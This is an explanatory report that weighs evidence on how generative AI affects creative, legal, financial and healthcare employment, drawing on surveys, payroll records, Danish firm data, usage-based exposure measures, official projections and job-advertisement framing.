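Designers like using AI to generate ideas. In a June 2026 survey by Adobe, which sells design software with AI features, 84.8% of American creative professionals were positive about AI's effect on brainstorming (*How AI is redistributing creative work*, 2026).

In 2024, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues showed 60 people an example design and asked them to sketch ideas of their own. Some used an AI image generator, some an image search, and some had no help. Those with the generator stuck more closely to the example. They also produced fewer ideas than people without help, and their ideas were less varied and less original. This was a short task with an early generator, so an experienced designer with current tools might do better.

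Zhou and Lee analysed more than four million pictures from an art-sharing site and found that artists who adopted AI produced about 25% more work. Viewers were also more likely to mark that work as a favourite. The artists' most novel subjects became more novel, but their average picture became less so.

Goldberg and Lam's 2025 draft of the stock image study found that AI increased the variety of images on the platform, but the 2026 summary emphasises that AI images are heavily concentrated in a few kinds, which may limit their value. Both findings can be true if AI images differ from existing human-made images but resemble each other. Sellers without AI responded by moving into niches.

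Many designers think AI makes creative work more alike. Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity* reports that 81% of designers in a British survey held that view, compared with 63% of writers and journalists. But one survey question was whether AI work "often feels homogenised", wording that encourages agreement, and designers have a stake in the answer.

### Does AI amplify creative workers?

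Popa and colleagues read job advertisements as showing that AI multiplies human creativity. This claim has some support if it means that people produce more, as the artists in Zhou and Lee's study and the stock image sellers as a group did, but much less if it means that designers earn more.

May (2026), in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, reports on a survey of 1,033 creatives by Envato, which sells stock images and design templates. Of the creatives surveyed, 58% used AI every day, but only one in four had gained financially from it. More than half didn't tell their clients they used it. Some may fear that clients would object, while others may want to keep charging for the hours the work used to take.

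AI can make a designer more productive but reduce their income. Suppose an illustrator does 20 commissions a year at £500 each, and each takes 20 hours. AI cuts the time to 14 hours, but four clients start making their own pictures. The illustrator's hourly earnings rise from £25 to about £36, but annual income falls from £10,000 to £8,000. The illustrator also works 176 fewer hours a year, which is a benefit only if they can find other paid work or value the free time.

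The time saved may not last, either, because a client who can see ten versions of a poster in an afternoon may ask for more. Makridis, in *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, suggests that creative work is becoming more iterative and may demand more time and coordination before pay adjusts.

### Is demand elastic enough for jobs to grow?

OpenAI expects lower prices to bring in many new buyers of graphic design, so its jobs framework puts graphic designers among the occupations that could grow. The stock image market did grow a lot, but buyers came for the wider choice and better quality. Prices stayed the same, so this growth doesn't test whether lower prices bring in more buyers.

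The extra sales may have created work. Based on the revised figures, for every 100 new images before the policy there were 236 afterwards, 85 made without AI and 151 with it. At an hour per picture made without AI, total working time stays the same if an AI picture takes about six minutes, and rises if it takes longer. Sellers get a fixed share of each sale, so their combined income probably rose too. But many of the new sellers may never have been photographers or illustrators, and much of the gain went to people who used AI.

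Demand for freelance designers does not seem to be highly elastic. Making an image became much cheaper after 2022, yet postings for image work fell by 17%. If demand were highly elastic, postings should have risen, unless clients had begun to order more work in each posting. That is unlikely, because Hui and colleagues found that freelancers' earnings fell.

The difference probably depends on who makes the extra images. Stock image customers still buy them, partly because platforms offer a reliable source and clear usage rights. A café owner who wants a poster can make one with AI instead of paying a designer, and copyright gives the owner little reason not to. In Bessen's cotton mill example, people who wanted more cloth bought it from the mills, whereas customers who want more images can make them themselves.

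Those who gain from AI may already have been better off. Foley (2026), in *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?*, reports that AI adoption is higher among creatives who can "afford to take the risk". A designer with savings and loyal clients can spend a month learning new tools, while one who depends on small commissions may lose that work to AI before having time to learn.

There is much less evidence about staff designers. An interface designer at a software company also has to find out what users need and agree the result with engineers, so generating screens faster removes only part of the job. The company might use the time saved to test more versions with users or leave the next design vacancy unfilled. The marketplace studies can't show which is happening because they cover only freelancers.

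## What do studies across occupations find about jobs?

Payroll and government records cover many occupations in the same way, so researchers can use them to compare jobs that AI could affect a lot with jobs it could barely affect. By contrast, bank headcounts don't separate analysts from tellers, and data from freelance marketplaces leave out staff designers.

### Young workers in American payroll records

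*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. The August 2026 version follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by theoretical exposure to AI, using scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, and divides them into fifths.

They found no sign of widespread job loss. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

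Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their employer has fallen at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Base pay has barely diverged between the two groups, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

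The ranking puts many of the professionals in healthcare, law, finance and design at the same level of exposure. In the first three sectors, clerical and support jobs rank higher:

| Exposure | Healthcare | Law | Finance | Design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest fifth | Medical secretaries, records technicians | Paralegals, legal secretaries | Accountants, tellers, loan officers | – |
| Second-highest fifth | Family doctors, nurse practitioners | Lawyers | Financial analysts, personal financial advisers | Graphic designers, art directors |
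| Lower fifths | Registered nurses, nursing assistants, home health aides | – | – | – |

### Automating and augmenting uses

To separate automated from augmentative use, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also drew on Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. For each occupation, they measured both kinds of use and overall use, then estimated how each was related to the change in employment, holding the other two fixed.

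Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automated use of AI. The link weakens with age and almost disappears among workers in their forties. Augmentative use had no clear link with young people's employment, but among workers aged 41 to 49, growth was 2.4 points higher in occupations with one standard deviation more of this use.

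These results are the study's best evidence that the way people use AI matters for jobs. They held when the researchers replaced the early 2025 usage records with newer ones, although a simpler comparison of occupations by augmentative use gave mixed results with the newer records. The records also don't identify the user, so when a small business owner has Claude do the bookkeeping, it counts as automated use by accountants.

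In the early 2025 records, accountants and receptionists were among the occupations with the most automated use. Registered nurses were among those with the most augmentative use, and bank tellers were among those with the least.

### Weaknesses of the payroll study

Critics disputed the study as soon as its first version appeared, Fortune (2026) reports. Its sample of ADP customers doesn't represent the whole economy, because it has few very small firms and leaves out any that opened or closed after January 2021. If new companies are hiring the young people whom established ones turn away, the study overstates young people's job losses.

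The researchers compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, for 2022 to 2024. The table shows young people's employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus their growth in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points.

| Industries | ADP payroll records | Household survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
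| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| All industries | −13.2 | −2.2 |

The two sources show similar results for the industries that include law firms, banks and many design studios, but gaps in opposite directions for education, health and public administration, the group that includes hospitals. Part of that difference comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Without the weights, the survey's gap for this group shrinks by 13 points but is still positive. The national evidence therefore gives little reason to think that AI has reduced young people's employment in healthcare.

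The headline figure is also now calculated differently. Earlier versions reported declines of 13% and then 16%, after adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm. The 19% has no such adjustment, so the comparable figure from a year earlier is 15%. The adjusted estimates still show a decline, but they now depend more on the details of the method.

### Danish firms that adopted AI

ADP's records are anonymous, so they don't show which firms use AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) has that information for Denmark. It links a late 2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official monthly records of earnings, hours and jobs. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including legal professionals, accountants and financial advisers. It did not include doctors, nurses or designers.

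Researchers compared workers who used AI chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. Chatbot users earned 4% to 9% more, but they had already earned that much more before chatbots existed. When the researchers measured changes from November 2022, they found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

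At workplaces with no AI policy, tools or training, about 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks. The share was roughly twice as high where employers promoted AI. For legal professionals, these new tasks included writing rules for using AI. Among users who saved time with chatbots, 85% spent some of it on other tasks.

In Denmark, young people's employment also fell in several exposed occupations, including law, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Early-career workers held about 8% of jobs in the exposed occupations, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between late 2022 and late 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption by employers could explain at most 0.14 points of this fall, less than a quarter.

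That upper limit assumes that a firm's use of AI affects only its own staff. An employer that expects AI to do junior work soon may stop hiring before adopting any, and a firm may lose business to a competitor that uses AI. Either way, jobs would disappear at workplaces that count as non-adopters. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also a milder form of adoption than rebuilding a department around AI.

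The biggest limitation is that the Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much office work. The estimates for single occupations are also imprecise, so the study could have missed a moderate effect on legal professionals alone. The Danish and ADP records both cover only employees, so neither study would detect an illustrator's lost commissions.

### Observed exposure and unemployment

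Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, the economists who built Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, used it to look for effects on unemployment. The measure counts automated use fully and augmentative use at half weight, and it excludes tasks with too little work-related use. Suppose someone spends 40% of the week on document review that Claude does alone, 40% on drafting with Claude's help and 20% on calls without AI. Their score is 40% plus half of 40%, or 60%. If Claude only assisted with the review too, the score would be 40%.

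The half weight is a judgment rather than an estimate based on what happened to jobs. The payroll results suggest it may be too high for predicting young people's employment, since augmentative use had no clear link with job losses. With this weight, a profession that used Claude only as an assistant could score as high as 50%, even if that use threatened few jobs.

Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of American workers most exposed to AI with the 30% whose occupations have an exposure score of zero. Unemployment has moved similarly in the two groups since ChatGPT's release. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would reveal a recession among white-collar workers but could miss a smaller effect.

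They did find a possible slowdown in hiring among young workers. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start jobs in exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level, relative to unexposed occupations. This result is barely statistically significant, and they found no such drop among older workers. The slowdown may not appear in unemployment figures because graduates who have never worked have no previous occupation in the survey, and some return to university or take another kind of job.

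### Why the results conflict

The American and Danish studies both find that young people are losing ground in exposed occupations. Their main disagreement is about whether AI is the cause. Several other things changed at about the same time:

- **Interest rates.** American rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. In the payroll data, young people's employment grew 17.9 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, and taking account of each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changes this only to 17.8. But the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected hiring in offices.
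- **Pandemic hiring.** Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when people could do many of these jobs from home. Their lead over less exposed occupations grew by about 13 points and later fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, and this was complete by late 2022. The other 17 need another explanation.
- **Education.** Exposed jobs employ more graduates. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the 17.9-point gap shrinks to 9.1. It falls to 8.0 after controls for interest rates and remote work as well, and is then no longer statistically significant.

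The education result is the hardest to interpret. Students whose schooling suffered in the pandemic may be less attractive to employers for reasons unrelated to AI. But language models are especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. If the models are replacing graduates for that reason, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the control as a range.

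Researchers also disagree about how much remote work explains the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found a link.

Slow adjustment could reconcile some of the findings. An employer may spend a year or two training staff and rewriting procedures before deciding how many people it needs. Danish workplaces adopting AI may have been at that stage in 2024. The American gap has kept growing since then, long after interest rates peaked, which fits a gradual effect of AI better than a temporary shock.

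Studies that rely on old exposure scores may also underestimate AI's effect on jobs. *GPTs are GPTs* rated tasks in 2023, and today's models can do much more. If AI now affects occupations that the scores class as less exposed, the difference between those occupations and the more exposed ones will be smaller than AI's full effect.

The fall in London job vacancies has several possible causes, so we can't tell from their number alone how much AI contributed. Vacancies across the United Kingdom peaked at about 1.3 million in spring 2022 and were already falling when ChatGPT came out. The Bank of England had been raising interest rates since December 2021, and in April 2025 the government increased the tax that employers pay on wages. Firms such as Clifford Chance were moving support work to cheaper countries, and some employers were probably using AI to manage with fewer juniors. It would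 help to know whether vacancies fell further at employers that had adopted AI than at similar employers that hadn't.

### Eighteen occupations on an official list

In 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics named 18 occupations as examples of jobs it expected AI to affect. Gizmodo's *American Jobs with AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show* gives the full list. It includes jobs from all four sectors, such as paralegals, legal secretaries, graphic designers, credit clerks, insurance agents and medical secretaries.

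Together these occupations have about 10 million jobs. Their employment fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total American employment rose by 0.8%, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses in roles exposed to AI*. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing quickly, employment fell by 1.6%, the second consecutive fall of that size.

Customer service representatives account for most of that 1.6% fall. They lost 130,180 jobs, out of a total of roughly 145,000 if the 17 occupations have about nine million jobs between them. The other 16 barely shrank overall, although some fell sharply, such as credit authorisers, checkers and clerks, whose number has dropped by 26.2% since May 2022. The Bureau collects these figures over a three-year cycle, so they are slow to reflect changes.

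Medical secretaries are an exception. They do similar work to legal secretaries, and the Bureau expected AI to affect both, but demand for healthcare has apparently grown fast enough to outweigh any time AI saves them.

The Daily Herald also reports a Goldman Sachs analysis of job openings. Openings have fallen below their pre-pandemic level in occupations where AI can substitute for workers, and have fallen more gradually where AI mainly augments workers. This agrees with the payroll study, but openings were exceptionally high after the pandemic, and some occupations had further to fall.

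### Projections and exposure categories

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, project that total employment will grow by 3.5% from 2025 to 2035. The Bureau expects growth of 8.0% for doctors, nurses and other health practitioners, and 13.3% for healthcare support workers, such as home health aides, mainly because the population is ageing. It expects legal occupations to grow about as fast as the average. It says generative AI may limit demand for some jobs in arts, entertainment and media, the wider group that includes design. The previous edition, which covered 2024 to 2034, projected faster-than-average growth for business and financial occupations.

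These projections are poor evidence about whether AI will cause mass unemployment, because the Bureau assumes it won't. The Bureau assumes full employment in the final year and has technology improve at its historical pace. It adjusts for AI only where it sees convincing evidence. It explains that it has no data on how AI's productivity gains will differ between industries, and those differences are what would shift jobs from one industry to another.

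The Bureau of Labor Statistics published a new rating of every occupation's exposure to AI as low, moderate, high or very high alongside its projections. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five outside measures. Three are theoretical, including *GPTs are GPTs*, and two use records of how people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The Bureau ranks all 831 occupations on each measure, takes the median rank within each type, and groups occupations with similar results.

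The categories do not distinguish automation from augmentation. Anthropic's measure, one of the five inputs, gives more weight to automated use, but the combined rating does not show this distinction.

TechInformed reports that 206 occupations are rated very high. They include customer service representatives, whose numbers the Bureau expects to shrink by 5%, and web developers, whose numbers it expects to grow by nearly 4%. The rating is dated, because its theoretical measures assume AI no better than that of mid-2023. Most of its five inputs also leave out image and video generation. This matters most for designers, because an illustrator could have a modest rating for text while clients use AI to make the pictures.

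### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. In 2025, employers cited AI for about 55,000 of roughly 1.2 million cuts, or less than 5%.

Critics accuse some of these employers of "AI washing", or using AI as an excuse for cuts they would have made anyway. A company sounds better managed if it says AI has made it more efficient than if it admits it hired too many people. The recruiters who doubted that AI alone explained Baker McKenzie's cuts made a mild version of this charge.

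The evidence that companies use AI as an excuse for job cuts is stronger in some cases than in others. The redundancies Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed look more like a bad forecast than an excuse, because the bank had introduced its voice bot and seems to have believed it would work. The evidence is stronger for Citigroup, which partly credits AI for cuts it had already planned in early 2024.

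Some employers instead have an incentive to play down AI's role in job cuts. A hospital or bank that expects trouble with a union may describe an AI-related cut as restructuring. The count of 55,000 could therefore be too high or too low. It also leaves out reduced hiring, which the payroll study suggests is the main way young workers have lost out. In the Census survey, only 2% of firms using AI reported that it had reduced their employment.

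Unemployment insurance claims are a better guide to who loses work than employers' statements, which can be spin, though claims can't show why an employer cut a post. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California claims by Hyman and colleagues, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in occupations exposed to AI.

### Does framing predict employment?

If employers' language reflects how they plan to use AI, job growth should be stronger in sectors that present it as an assistant than in sectors that present it as a replacement. The simplest check is to compare the language of job advertisements, which Popa and colleagues measured, with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of job growth for 2024 to 2034.

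| Sector | Language in job advertisements | Projected growth | Occupational group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthcare | Assistance | 7.2% | Health practitioners and technical staff |
| Finance | More automation | 5.2% | Business and financial operations |
| Design | Assistance | 2.8% | Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media |
| Law | Assistance | 2.7% | Legal |
| All occupations | – | 3.1% | – |

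Finance ranks second among the four fields in projected job growth, although it would rank last if the way advertisements frame AI predicted growth. Law and design, where advertisements lean towards presenting AI as an assistant, were projected to grow more slowly than the average occupation.

This comparison is crude because the projections are forecasts and the groups are much broader than the professions. "Business and financial operations", for example, includes human resources staff and management consultants. With only four sectors, finance would have a one in four chance of coming last by luck, so even a perfect match would have proved little.

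The evidence on employment is mixed. Healthcare gained jobs in May 2026 and financial activities lost them, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), which fits how AI is described in the two fields. But a single month is weak evidence, and ageing patients are a simpler explanation for the growth in healthcare. Freelance designers have lost commissions even though advertisements for design jobs describe AI as an assistant. The payroll study groups law firms with banks, so it can't show whether the different ways they describe AI are associated with different outcomes for young workers.

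Theoretical exposure doesn't explain the difference in language either, since lawyers, financial analysts and graphic designers are all in the second-highest fifth. How people use AI may be more informative. Much of the AI use in accountants' tasks is automated, while much of it in nurses' tasks is augmentative. That matches the language in finance and healthcare, but the use and the language could both reflect the work itself. Accountants handle standard records that software can process alone, and nurses look after patients.

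Popa and colleagues measured framing, while the payroll, Danish and Anthropic studies followed employment. None of them did both, so none can show whether the way an employer talks about AI predicts what happens to its staff.

A proper test would score only the sentences in which employers mention AI, then track those employers' staff numbers and freelance spending for several years. It would compare employers that recruit for the same occupations, use AI to a similar extent and were growing at a similar rate beforehand. Researchers would have to record the language before any job cuts, because an employer that has just dismissed people has a good reason to say AI is only there to help.
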